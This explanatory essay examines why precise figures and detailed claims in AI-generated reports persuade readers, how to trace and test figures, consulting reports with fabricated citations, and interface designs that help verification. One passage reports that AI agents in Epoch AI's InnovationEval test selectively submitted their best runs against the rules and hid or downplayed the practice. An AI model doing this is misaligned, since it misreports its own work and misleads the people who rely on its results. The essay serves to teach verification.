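Names, objects and places can have the same effect as digits. In the late 1980s, Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus found that trivial details in an eyewitness's testimony could sway mock jurors. Jurors may reason that a witness who remembers what a customer bought must also remember the culprit's face. Detail can also be a good cue to honesty. Verschuere and colleagues (2023) found that people distinguished lies from truths better when they relied only on how detailed a statement was than when they went by overall impression. Human liars have to make up each detail, remember it and avoid contradicting it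 later, so many keep their stories vague.

Even among people, the cue weakens when the speaker knows little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) point out that such a speaker may be unable to give an answer exact enough to be useful without a high risk of being wrong. In their experiments, people in this position often gave a more exact answer than their confidence justified, but they could avoid doing so when "don't know" was an option. A report-writing system that has to fill every cell of a table is in a similar position, and the language-learning column in OpenAI's launch example shows one possible result.

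### Detail without knowledge

Every added detail, like every added claim, is another chance to be wrong. Suppose that a sentence in the invented report contains ten details, such as a name, a job title, an institution, a date and a sample size. If each is 95% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that they are all right is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A sentence with ten details, each 95% likely to be right, has about a 60% chance of being entirely right if errors are independent, and a 95% chance if the details are always right or wrong together. The chance usually lies between these figures, because several details may come from the same page. A vaguer sentence with only two of the details would have at least a 90% chance of being entirely right, yet many readers would probably find the longer one more convincing.

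Readers would have good reason to trust a detailed sentence more if a knowledgeable person had written it. Each detail adds something that could be wrong, but the writer's ability to supply it is evidence that they know the subject. Suppose people give an exact figure in 60% of their true claims and 10% of their false ones. The likelihood ratio is 6, so an exact figure raises the probability that a claim is true from 80% to 96%. If a model gives exact figures equally often in its true and false claims, an exact figure is no evidence that the claim is true, and it still adds a way for the claim to be wrong.

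A model can supply details it hasn't learned because it writes one token at a time, choosing each from the tokens that its training makes likely at that point. The words "a survey of" often come before a number, so a model learns to put a number there even if it has never learned which one. For a fact that appears in thousands of documents, such as the year the Second World War ended, nearly all the probability falls on the right digits. For an obscure survey, the probability may be spread over many plausible numbers, but the model still has to write something. The sentence looks the same in both cases. Developers can train models to be less specific when they are uncertain, as a later section explains.

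A deep research system can look figures up instead of relying on memory, which should help a great deal. But if a subagent records "37.4%" without its context, the lead agent has to supply a description, so a real figure may appear in a sentence that is partly a guess.

### Does precision persuade when it comes from a machine?

Two sets of experiments give different answers. In the first, Zhang and Schwarz asked 112 Americans to estimate what shops pay for a DVD drive that they sell for either $30 or $29.75. Some participants read that this was the price at a major retailer. The others chose three online retailers, saw a message saying that a program was fetching prices and calculating, and then saw the same figure as the average price. The last column gives the effect size d, which is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations:

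| Source of the price | Estimate below $30 | Estimate below $29.75 | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $8.20 | $4.70 | 0.82 |
| Computer program | $7.60 | $8.10 | 0.1 |

Participants' estimates stayed much closer to the price when the retailer gave an exact one, but exactness made no significant difference when the price came from the program. In Zhang and Schwarz's explanation, people assume that a retailer chose to be exact for a reason, but a program has no such intention.

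The experiment had only about 28 people in each group, and its result may have as much to do with averages as with computers. A retailer sets its own price, so $29.75 may suggest that it calculated the price from its costs. An average of three prices is likely to be an odd-looking number whether a person or a computer calculates it.

Precision also has to be relevant to the estimate. In a second study, participants learned that the basketball player with the fifth-best shooting record scored on either 50% or 50.2% of his shots. Those who saw 50.2% guessed 47.3% for the eighth-ranked player, while those who saw 50% guessed 41.0%. The decimal made no significant difference to guesses for the player ranked 108th, but the figure itself still affected them. In a follow-up, participants guessed about 33% for that player after seeing either figure and 42% after seeing neither. A wrong figure in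 a report may likewise influence readers even when its precision does not.

In the second set of experiments, reported in *When do you trust AI?*, Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021) ran five studies of how consumers respond to exact and inexact figures in recommendations from AI. Exact figures led consumers to rate the information more highly and strengthened their intentions to act on it. In three of the studies, the results indicated that exact figures worked by increasing trust. The size of the effect depended on how accurate the AI's information was and on the quality of the products it recommended.

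These experiments are probably a better guide to conversational AI than the one with the price calculator. A chatbot writes in sentences, answers questions and appears to choose its words, so people may interpret its "37.4%" much as they would a person's. In a report with citations, they may also assume the precision comes from the cited source. This is an inference from Zhang and Schwarz's explanation, and neither set of experiments tested it.

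The two results may also both be correct, because they concern different outcomes. One experiment measured how far people's estimates moved from a price, while the others measured evaluations and intentions. Someone could trust an exact figure more without using it differently in a calculation.

*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that people may take precision as a sign of expertise unless it seems unwarranted. A forecast that 23.7% of jobs will disappear by 2045 might make a reader suspicious, because nobody could know that. The same figure reported from last year's survey wouldn't stand out. Readers are therefore more likely to catch false precision about things nobody could know than about things someone could have measured.

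No experiment seems to have varied how specific the claims in an AI research report are, so we don't know how much a decimal place adds to a reader's trust in the full report. *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice* (Su, 2026) compared "precise" with supportive chatbot advice in a study of 227 participants, but "precise" meant structured, careful wording, such as a numbered list of steps, rather than more exact figures. That style had only limited effects on trust in the chatbot's competence.

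### More claims, more persuasion, less accuracy

A report can also be detailed because it makes many claims, even if they aren't exact. The best evidence on this comes from research on political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 language models argued in conversation for assigned positions on 707 issues. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to moral values or provide facts and evidence.

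The instruction to provide facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. It also produced the most checkable claims. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-filled conversations may have contributed to the effect.

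The same instruction made some models less accurate. The table shows the share of accurate claims for the two most persuasive models:

| Model | Instructed to provide facts | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

When the researchers combined everything that increased persuasion, the models made an average of 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The overall average was 5.6 claims, with 16.0% inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one overall.

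The inaccurate claims don't seem to have persuaded people by being inaccurate. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also had no additional persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of supplying more facts than a model can get right.

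A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion across 13 groups of conversations, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. When the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than coached debaters. This limit also changed the length and speed of the messages, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. However, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

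Participants hardly noticed when the claims were inaccurate. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05.

The effect could be smaller for research reports, because the models in these conversations were trying to persuade and people could reply to them. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. But a reader of the invented report faces 100 claims at once, and nothing in these results suggests that people would be able to tell which are true just by reading them.

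### Real figures in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication*, an October 2026 study of papers by AI research agents, suggests that readers who suspect a model of making up its figures are often looking for the wrong error. The agents had run experiments and written up the results. The benchmark they took part in had kept all their files, so the study's researchers could check whether a figure in a paper came from the experiment it was supposed to describe.

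The researchers labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers. Of these, 158 were traceable to the right result, 53 had no proper support, and 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Of the 53 unsupported figures, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to something else. That share was 81% after the researchers adjusted for how they had chosen the sample. The other six weren't in the files, but this doesn't prove that the agent invented them, because it may have calculated them without saving them.

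The misattributed figures came from many places:

| What the paper reported | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the new method | The standard deviation from a different run |
| A score of 0.9992 for the new method | The method it was competing against |
| An average over three runs | A single run |
| A multiplier of 1.57 | A timer that read 1.57 seconds |

The obvious check, searching the agent's files for the number alone, accepted 87–95% of the unsupported claims. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, but the closest match was a configuration setting. The researchers also searched for values they had deliberately made wrong, and 88% of those matched something.

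A web page has far fewer numbers than an agent's files, so chance matches should be rarer when a reader checks an ordinary citation. The share of misattributed figures may also differ in reports that summarize other people's work, since all these papers came from one benchmark in the computational and physical sciences. But finding "37.4%" on the cited page still doesn't show that the report attributes it correctly, because a misattributed figure also appears somewhere in the source material.

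### How to trace a figure

To trace a figure, a reader has to establish what the number described in its original setting. Suppose the invented report claims that AI note-taking software cut nurses' paperwork by 37.4% in March 2025. A reader can ask six questions:

1. Source: who produced the number? The footnote leads to a press release, which links to a pilot study with the original data.
2. Unit: what does the number measure? The study measured minutes spent writing notes for each patient, which fell from 18.2 to 11.4.
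3. Denominator: what is it a percentage of? The fall of 6.8 minutes is 37.4% of the time spent on notes. Nurses also spent 21.8 minutes per patient on other forms, so their total paperwork fell by only 17%.
4. Population: whom did the researchers study? The participants were 24 volunteers on two wards.
5. Date: when did they take the measurements? They took them in autumn 2024 and published the study in March 2025.
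6. Experiment: which group or condition does the number belong to? These nurses had a clerical assistant as well as the software. In a second group, which had only the software, note-writing fell from 18.2 to 16.0 minutes, or 12.1%.

The 37.4% figure is genuine, but the sentence in the report is wrong about what it measures, whom it covers, when it applies and what caused it. Searching the press release for "37.4%" would have found the number at once without revealing any of these errors.

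A reader can usually answer most of these questions from the table's row and column headings, caption and notes. Starting there is safer than starting from the highlighted search result, because a reader who has already found the number tends to look for reasons why it fits. A failed search isn't conclusive either. The original table in the example contains 18.2 and 11.4 but not 37.4%, and another source might give the same figure as 0.374.

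Dates and names need similar care. A page can give different dates for an event, the data collection, publication and the latest update, and a report may give any of them as "in March 2025". A news article may quote several people, so finding a person's name in it doesn't show that they said what the report attributes to them.

A figure can pass all six questions and still mislead if the writer picked it from many attempts. The research group Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that AI agents overstated their results when it asked them to invent a better way to train AI models. According to *Beyond fabrication*, the agents in this test, called InnovationEval, ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of the practice. Without the selection that the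 rules didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

Picking the best of several results can make chance variation look like an improvement. If 20 runs differ only by chance and their results follow a bell curve, the best will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. When a report calls a figure the best, highest or fastest, the reader should therefore also ask how many results the writer chose from.

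### Testing whether a figure is possible

Readers can detect some errors without the original data. The GRIM test, which Brown and Heathers published in 2017, checks whether an average is possible for a given number of people. It works when every answer is a whole number, as with ratings from 1 to 5.

Suppose the invented report says that 20 people gave a product an average rating of 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, so the reader multiplies the average by the number of people:

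3.47 × 20 = 69.4

Twenty whole-number ratings can't average 3.47, even with rounding. The nearest possible totals are 69 and 70, which give averages of 3.45 and 3.50.

This could be a reporting error rather than a made-up figure. If one person skipped the question, 19 ratings could add up to 66, and 66/19 rounds to 3.47, so the average may be right and the sample size wrong. The reader can check by looking for the number of people who answered that question.

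The test works best with small samples. With 20 people, only 20 of the 100 possible two-digit decimal endings can occur, so a made-up average would fail about 80% of the time. With 100 people or more, every average with two decimals is possible, so the test can't detect a made-up one. If each person's score is an average of several questions, the limit of 100 applies to the total number of answers, so the test stops working at a smaller sample size.

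The same reasoning applies to percentages of people. In a sample of 20, each person is 5%, so no group can make up 37.4% of it. No sample of fewer than 91 people can produce 37.4%, unless the researchers weighted the answers. But the test doesn't apply to the 37.4% fall in the nursing example, because minutes don't have to be whole numbers.

Human researchers make many arithmetical errors too. *Beyond fabrication* cites the program statcheck, which recalculated about 250,000 statistical results in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers. An impossible figure is a reason to check the source more closely, whether or not AI was involved. A possible figure can still belong to the wrong group, so passing the test doesn't replace the six questions.

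### What it means when a figure can't be traced

The study of agents' papers also presents a program that traces figures automatically. It finds a number in the agent's result files, then compares the words around it in the paper with the labels around it in the file. It also tries nearby wrong values, which for 0.4583 run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program certifies a figure only if the labels fit well and the real value fits better than all the wrong ones.

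Of the 85 claims that the program certified, human annotators judged 78 to be traceable, a precision of 92%. The trade-off was low coverage, because the program could certify only 23% of claims. For example, it often missed correct figures in sentences with several numbers, because the other words in the sentence weakened the match.

Of the 126 claims that the program didn't certify, the annotators judged 80 to be traceable. Anyone who treated "not verified" as "false" would have rejected those 80 along with the 46 unsupported ones. A certified figure can still be wrong, because the program only establishes which experiment produced it, not whether the experiment was any good.

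Given the same evidence as the annotators, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 recognized 95% of the traceable claims, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, all of them misattributed. The tracing program accepted only seven unsupported claims but recognized fewer of the traceable ones. On claims that the researchers hadn't used to adjust either method, both methods classified the same 52 as traceable, and 51 of them were. It is therefore better to use both methods and have a person check the claims on which they disagree than to rely on either alone.

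Checking only a paper's headline figures can make its other figures seem more reliable than they are. The benchmark's AI judge rated papers by Claude Opus 5.5 about as highly for integrity as papers by GPT-5.6 Sol, but the tracing program certified only 14% of Opus's figures, against 63% of Sol's. The judge looked at only a few numbers in each paper, and Opus may have reported those correctly while leaving many others hard to trace. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis because they didn't label enough of Opus's claims to confirm it.

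Readers who trace figures by hand will run into similar limits. For example, the writer may have calculated the figure from two others without showing how. A reader who gives up after ten minutes has learned little about whether the figure is true. It makes sense to mark it as unverified, and to look for another source if the report's conclusion depends on it.

### How exact a figure needs to be

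A rounded figure can be more useful than an exact one to a reader who has traced it and wants to repeat it to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues recruited 1,300 people to read three news excerpts containing six numbers. Some saw exact numbers, such as 41,282, and others saw rounded ones, such as 40,000. Participants then tried to recall the numbers, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the exact value. People who had seen the rounded numbers were more than 20 percentage points more likely to be correct. The researchers chose rounded numbers that were within 10% of the exact ones, so the result applies to readers who need only a rough idea of size.

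Rounding discards information, however. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2023) discusses a forecaster who puts the chance of a famine at 12% and is tempted to say "10%" or "pretty unlikely" to avoid sounding overconfident. It recommends keeping the precise estimate and stating separately how firm it is. A rounded number has to convey both the estimate and the doubt about it, so listeners can't tell whether "10%" is a rough guess or an exact value that happens to be round.

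With either approach, people can keep the context that is missing from a misattributed figure. Someone repeating the result of the invented nursing study could say that note-writing time fell by "about 37% among 24 volunteers who also had an assistant". This drops the decimal place, which few listeners would need, but keeps the details needed to interpret the figure.

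## Published reports that got past their reviewers

Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC, Accenture and the US government have all published reports with invented, garbled or irrelevant references. This happened even though the people who approve a report for publication usually have more time to read than participants did in the experiments described so far. They also have an employer's reputation to protect, while most participants lost nothing by believing a false claim.

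### Invented studies with real authors

In May 2025, the government of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 526-page report by Deloitte, costing nearly $1.6 million, on staffing in the Canadian province's health service. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how, six months later, a local news outlet, the *Independent*, found that the report cited papers that didn't exist and drew on some of them for its cost-effectiveness analyses. Several of the nonexistent papers listed real researchers as authors, including people who said they had never worked together. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, told the outlet that a paper with her name on it "does not exist" and that she had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors.

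Earlier, the Australian government had paid Deloitte $290,000 for a 237-page report on welfare. A researcher noticed that it cited nonexistent papers and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. A quotation is one of the easiest things to check, because a reviewer only has to search the judgment for the words.

In May 2025, the Make America Healthy Again commission, led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a government report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies cited in the report didn't exist. One listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as an author, but she told NOTUS that she hadn't written it. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists five cases up to June 2026 in which AI-generated text or citations embarrassed governments.

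Real researchers' names probably helped these references get past reviewers. Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated citations tend to name prolific researchers, whom a specialist reviewer is likely to recognize. Searching for the exact title would have raised suspicion in each case, and emailing one of the named researchers could have confirmed whether the paper existed.

The names of well-known publishers can have the same effect. A 2025 report by EY Canada on fraud in loyalty schemes cited Forbes, McKinsey and Wired, among others. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and fake citations, checked the report's 27 references. It concluded that 16 didn't exist and another four "may not exist online", according to Raconteur. EY retracted the report, as Information Age reported.

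### Real pages that don't support the claim

KPMG's case is more instructive for reviewers because most of its references could be traced to real sources. In October 2025, the firm published a report on customer service and agentic AI (AI that carries out tasks with some independence). All 45 of its references were in case studies of named organizations. In June 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* tried to match each reference to a source. Five were accurate or nearly accurate, and 28 had a wrong or paraphrased title, often with a wrong author or date too. The other 12 were too vague to match with confidence.

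GPTZero also judged whether the 33 sources it could identify supported KPMG's claims. Combining its two sets of labels gives this table:

| Reference | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

The five accurate references did not appear to support their claims more often than the altered ones did, though five is too few for a firm comparison. A reviewer who corrected every title and date would have left just as many claims unsupported.

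In 11 of the 14 cases without support, the source didn't describe any AI agents. One article, about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, mentioned agents, but they were human staff. For a claim that AI agents predict disruption on Japanese railways, KPMG seems to have cited a 2019 press release about the railway company JR East joining a transport alliance. The press release doesn't mention AI.

UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what KPMG had written about them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*. KPMG's case studies looked well researched because they named companies and specific applications. GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of agentic AI in different countries, and that the tool supplied them whether or not the sources contained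 any. If so, the result resembles the language-learning column in OpenAI's launch example. Searching each source for the word "agent" or calling the organizations would have exposed most of the mismatches.

The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) made PwC's problems public in July 2026. GPTZero had examined four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026. One of them, *Transforming Governance*, promotes a framework called "Citizen Pulse" for analysing citizens' feedback, and claims that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia use it. The Danish, Saudi and Australian footnotes lead to general government web pages that don't mention it. The American footnote leads to a press release from the software company Qualtrics that mentions neither Citizen Pulse nor the two agencies supposedly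 using it.

A homepage can seldom confirm a specific claim, even if it belongs to a government website that looks authoritative. Lateral reading would have worked better here. When GPTZero searched for Citizen Pulse elsewhere, it found little except some surveys that PwC Australia ran under that name between 2018 and 2023. GPTZero accuses PwC in its headline of hallucinating a product, but since the surveys existed, the report may instead have exaggerated something real.

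Only four references across the four PwC reports met GPTZero's definition of a fake, so a search for nonexistent works would have missed most of the problems. One report cites the International Energy Agency for the claim that China has 13 million public charging points for electric vehicles, but the agency's figure is 3.58 million. GPTZero thinks the 13 million may be a count of electric cars. A reviewer who asked what the number originally measured would have caught the mistake.

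The same question would have helped with *Leapfrogging Development*, a 2025 paper on AI in African farming by Accenture and IE University in Spain. The paper says AI raised the accuracy of detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador to 99.1%. GPTZero found that the cited study was about cocoa in Africa, according to Tech Times' *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026). The exact figure may have suggested careful research, but it doesn't show which continent the data came from.

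GPTZero flagged 15 of the paper's 89 references. It flagged another 16 in two papers that Accenture researchers had posted online but that weren't official Accenture publications. The Tech Times headline calls all 31 fake, but the article warns against describing them as nonexistent studies, because GPTZero also flags real works with wrong details. *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) similarly refers to "as many as 15 fictitious citations".

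### Who could have checked

Readers usually can't easily tell who approved a report or what they looked at. Accenture's *Leapfrogging Development* gives more information than most, crediting four authors, two coordinators and two editors. Its preface mentions hallucination as a known limitation of generative AI, but this awareness evidently didn't prevent the report's errors, whether or not AI caused them.

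A long list of contributors can be reassuring, because each contributor may assume that someone else has opened the sources, and an outside reader may assume that several people have. The setting of the launch may also have reassured people, since IE University describes it as an official side event of the T20 summit, a meeting of think tanks that advise the G20. But nobody seems to have published interviews with the reviewers of any of these reports, so the cues they relied on can only be inferred.

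Accenture's researchers used only secondary sources, so the paper's references deserved particular attention. If a source didn't support a claim, there was no original data to support it.

Checking every reference would have been practical. At ten minutes each, KPMG's 45 references would have taken seven and a half hours, and Accenture's 89 just under 15. Some would have taken longer because consulting firms often give only a title, publisher and year, and GPTZero found that identifying a source without a link can take "extensive detective work". A reviewer who can't identify a source should send the reference back to its author, who ought to be able to find it quickly. That rule alone would have stopped the 12 vaguest references in KPMG's report.

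Automatic checks could take over some of this work. *Detecting AI Mistakes Before They Reach the Client*, by Rossignol and Luo, describes a project in which the consulting firm McKinsey sought to combine human review with software that detects hallucinations, citing media coverage of such cases. Software that only checks whether a cited work exists would have helped Deloitte and EY far more than KPMG or PwC.

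### What the publishers admit

The errors are easier to establish than their cause. The table gives each publisher's account, based on reports by Paoli, Tech Times, The Decoder, Going Concern and EMARKETER's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms*:

| Report | Publisher's explanation | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | It used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI service | A revised report and a partial refund |
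| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador | It used AI to support a few citations, but not to write the report | A promise to correct the citations |
| US government | "Formatting issues" | A corrected version |
| KPMG | It expects staff to validate content and verify sources | KPMG withdrew the report |
| PwC Middle East | No explanation of how the errors arose | Updates to "a limited number" of citations |
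| Accenture | "Human error", with "no evidence" of AI hallucination | A promise to correct and republish the paper |

Of the publishers in the table, only Deloitte has admitted using AI. Accenture declined to explain how it had ruled AI out. IE University said its authors were reviewing the sources and would correct any confirmed errors. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement in KPMG's report as unconfirmed.

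GPTZero's evidence of AI use varies in strength. One web address in a PwC report contains a tracking tag that names ChatGPT, which strongly suggests that someone got the link from ChatGPT. The tag doesn't show that ChatGPT wrote the sentence or that nobody read the page. The pattern of errors in KPMG's list also suggests AI use, because a person typing references would be unlikely to paraphrase nearly every title.

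The scores from GPTZero's text detector are weaker evidence. The detector gave an 84% chance that AI had written all of *Transforming Governance*, but Fortune (2026) notes that critics have often faulted such detectors for false positives. GPTZero also argues that fake citations, high detector scores and false claims tend to occur together in PwC's reports. However, GPTZero had already picked out those four reports as suspicious, and it does not compare them with reports that passed.

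Checking whether a cited work exists is more objective than recognizing AI-written prose, but it produces false alarms too. GPTZero says its citation tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed references, and that its false positive rate is higher because it flags anything it can't verify online. Suppose the invented report has 4 bad references among its 40, and the tool wrongly flags one good reference in ten. It would flag the four bad ones and about four good ones, so roughly half its warnings would be wrong. GPTZero says it checked the flagged Accenture references by hand, which should have removed many of these errors.

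Even a confirmed mistake may have a human cause. In May 2026, Toby Murray, who was helping select papers for a computer security conference, warned that minor errors in bibliographies were being mistaken for possible hallucinations. He pointed out that tools such as Google Scholar also make mistakes.

GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding errors, and its investigations end by inviting readers to try its software. But it published its verdict on each of KPMG's references, so anyone can repeat the check. The *Financial Times* also verified GPTZero's findings on KPMG and, according to International Accounting Bulletin, on PwC. GPTZero's evidence that sources don't match claims is therefore fairly strong, whatever caused the mismatches.

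### After publication

Deloitte said in both countries that its corrections didn't affect its findings. That is possible, but only if the findings never depended on the sources that were removed. In that case, readers who took the footnotes as the basis for the findings were mistaken and still need to know the real basis. Deloitte's claim is harder to accept in Newfoundland and Labrador, where some of the invented papers had contributed to the cost-effectiveness analyses.

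Corrections may also come too late to reach everyone who has read or repeated a claim. KPMG's report said that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority, while a KPMG survey published the same month reported 71% on a very similar measure. The difference may have an innocent explanation, but trade publications repeated the 55% before GPTZero questioned it. 360 Mozambique's *Study Argues That Mozambique Can Use AI to Capture More Value* repeated the main conclusions of Accenture's paper.

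AI systems repeat these claims too. GPTZero published conversations in which ChatGPT and Gemini drew on KPMG's report, and others in which those two and Perplexity repeated false claims from PwC. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, calls such errors "secondary hallucinations". They are hard to catch when checking a deep research report, because the citation is real, the cited passage supports the sentence and the publisher is well known. In KPMG's case, the reader has to follow the KPMG report's own footnote to discover the problem.

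### How common such reports are

These cases don't give an error rate, because we know about them only because someone found errors in them. GPTZero found the KPMG and PwC reports with an automated search for suspicious citations. This method is good at finding bad reports, but it can't reliably estimate how many there are. Calculating a rate would require a random sample that included reports with no errors.

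GPTZero checked 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and confirmed 100 fabricated citations in 51 of them, or about 1%. At least three reviewers had evaluated each paper, so expert review doesn't reliably catch even references to works that don't exist. But reviewers at such conferences mainly judge the research. The rate could also be quite different for consulting or government reports, which seldom go through outside peer review.

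The known cases probably also overrepresent errors that are easy to detect. Software can search for a cited title in seconds, but someone has to read the source to find that it covers the wrong continent. Errors are also easier to find in reports with full references than in those with vague references or none, so a publisher could avoid detection by citing less.

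## Interface designs that help readers tell right from wrong

A reviewer had to find and read a source cited in KPMG's report to learn that it didn't mention AI agents. An interface could save most of that work by showing the relevant passage beside the sentence that cites it. It could also show a verdict, a score or an explanation, which readers can take in faster but then have to trust. In experiments, most of these designs changed how much people trusted an answer, but only a few clearly helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

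### Supporting passages and AI explanations

Showing the source passage beside a claim lets readers see the evidence itself, not just a footnote number. In March 2026, a study by Irons, Cooper and colleagues, all at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared this design with two others. The 162 participants each checked 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals.

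On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had asked a language model for plausible but incorrect answers, then edited them to match the format and detail of the correct ones. One group of participants had the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates:

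| Support | Time per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 91% | 74% | 1.97 |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 84% | 81% | 1.87 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 98% | 41% | 1.83 |

People with AI explanations missed more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the full article, but were just as confident in their judgements. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) was only slightly lower. The explanations mainly made them more willing to accept answers, and they accepted nearly all the right ones and most of the wrong ones. People shown passages spent about 13 seconds less on each answer, with little loss of discernment.

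At these rates, a reader shown passages would accept about 4 of the invented report's 20 false claims and reject about 13 of its 80 true ones. A reader shown explanations would accept about 12 of the false claims and reject only one or two of the true ones.

Participants read that a different AI would check each answer, but the researchers had told that AI to justify the answer, which may have made its explanations more persuasive. Even so, it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. An AI told to look for errors might have helped more.

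The type of support did not significantly affect people's accuracy on simple answers, such as a location. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations, and slightly but not significantly more accurate than those with passages. A passage that shares words with a claim can omit a qualification that appears elsewhere in the source, so it should link to its place in the full text.

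Irons and colleagues excluded articles whose supporting material participants hadn't opened, so their results apply only to readers who look at it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) found that people checking facts with an AI used evidence when they could open it easily. They used it less often when they also had an AI-written explanation, so an explanation can replace checking the evidence. They still turned to the evidence when the explanation seemed flawed.

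Readers may judge answers more accurately if they can also see how good the explanations are. In *Believing without Seeing*, participants judged a model's answers to questions about pictures they couldn't see. Scores beside each explanation showed how faithfully it described the picture and how well it ruled out other answers. The scores improved participants' accuracy by 11.1% and reduced how often they believed wrong answers by 15.4%. Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, and they suggest that software could highlight these.

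### Marks for supported claims, and their own errors

A mark that depends on the source's content could be a more valid cue than a footnote number. *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested such a mark with 26 creative professionals, who used an AI assistant to develop climate stories. The assistant quoted from a library of 162 documents, and software compared each quotation with the source text. The interface underlined strong matches in green, partial matches in yellow and weak matches in red. Clicking a quotation opened the document at the right place. Participants also used a version with only numbered citations.

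With the underlines, participants' trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7. They hovered over citations six times as often, but 525 of the 555 hovers were on the underlines, which the plain version didn't have. Hovers on the citation numbers fell from about 90 to 30. Participants opened 2.6 documents each, up from 1.8, but the difference wasn't significant. They hovered more often over each doubtful quotation than over each green one, so the colours directed their attention.

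Xu and colleagues later checked all 84 yellow and red quotations and found that 79 were wrong. The assistant had fabricated 37, misattributed 36 and paraphrased 6. The warnings were nearly always justified, but nobody checked the 1,256 green quotations. If only 2% of those were wrong, about 25 bad quotations would have had a green underline. A green underline meant only that the words appeared in the document, not that they supported the assistant's argument.

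A "verified" badge makes this problem worse if readers take it as a guarantee. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95% of the traceable figures and 36% of the unsupported ones in AI agents' papers. If software badged true and false claims in the invented report at those rates, 76 true claims and about 7 false ones would get a badge. A claim with a badge would be about 92% likely to be true, compared with 80% for all claims in the report, so the badge would be useful. But readers who stopped checking claims with badges would miss the 7 or so false ones among them.

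The same software's badges would be less reliable on a worse report. If only 50 of the 100 claims were true, it would put badges on about 48 true claims and 18 false ones, so more than a quarter of the claims with badges would be false. A badge with a hidden error rate is another surface cue, because readers can't tell how much to trust it.

Designers can reduce this risk by using labels that name the check the software made. "Quotation found in source" is clearer than "verified". Similarly, the link checker urlhealth uses the label "live", which means only that a page opens. Designers can also publish the results of regular spot checks, including how many false claims got a badge and how many true ones didn't. These figures should come from reports similar to the one the reader is viewing.

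### Highlighting doubtful text

Highlighting breaks up the uniform appearance of a report. In an early experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues (*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, 2023) had people use AI search to make a shopping decision. Colour-coding the answers by the model's confidence made participants significantly more accurate. They were also much more likely to look for further information when the colour indicated low confidence.

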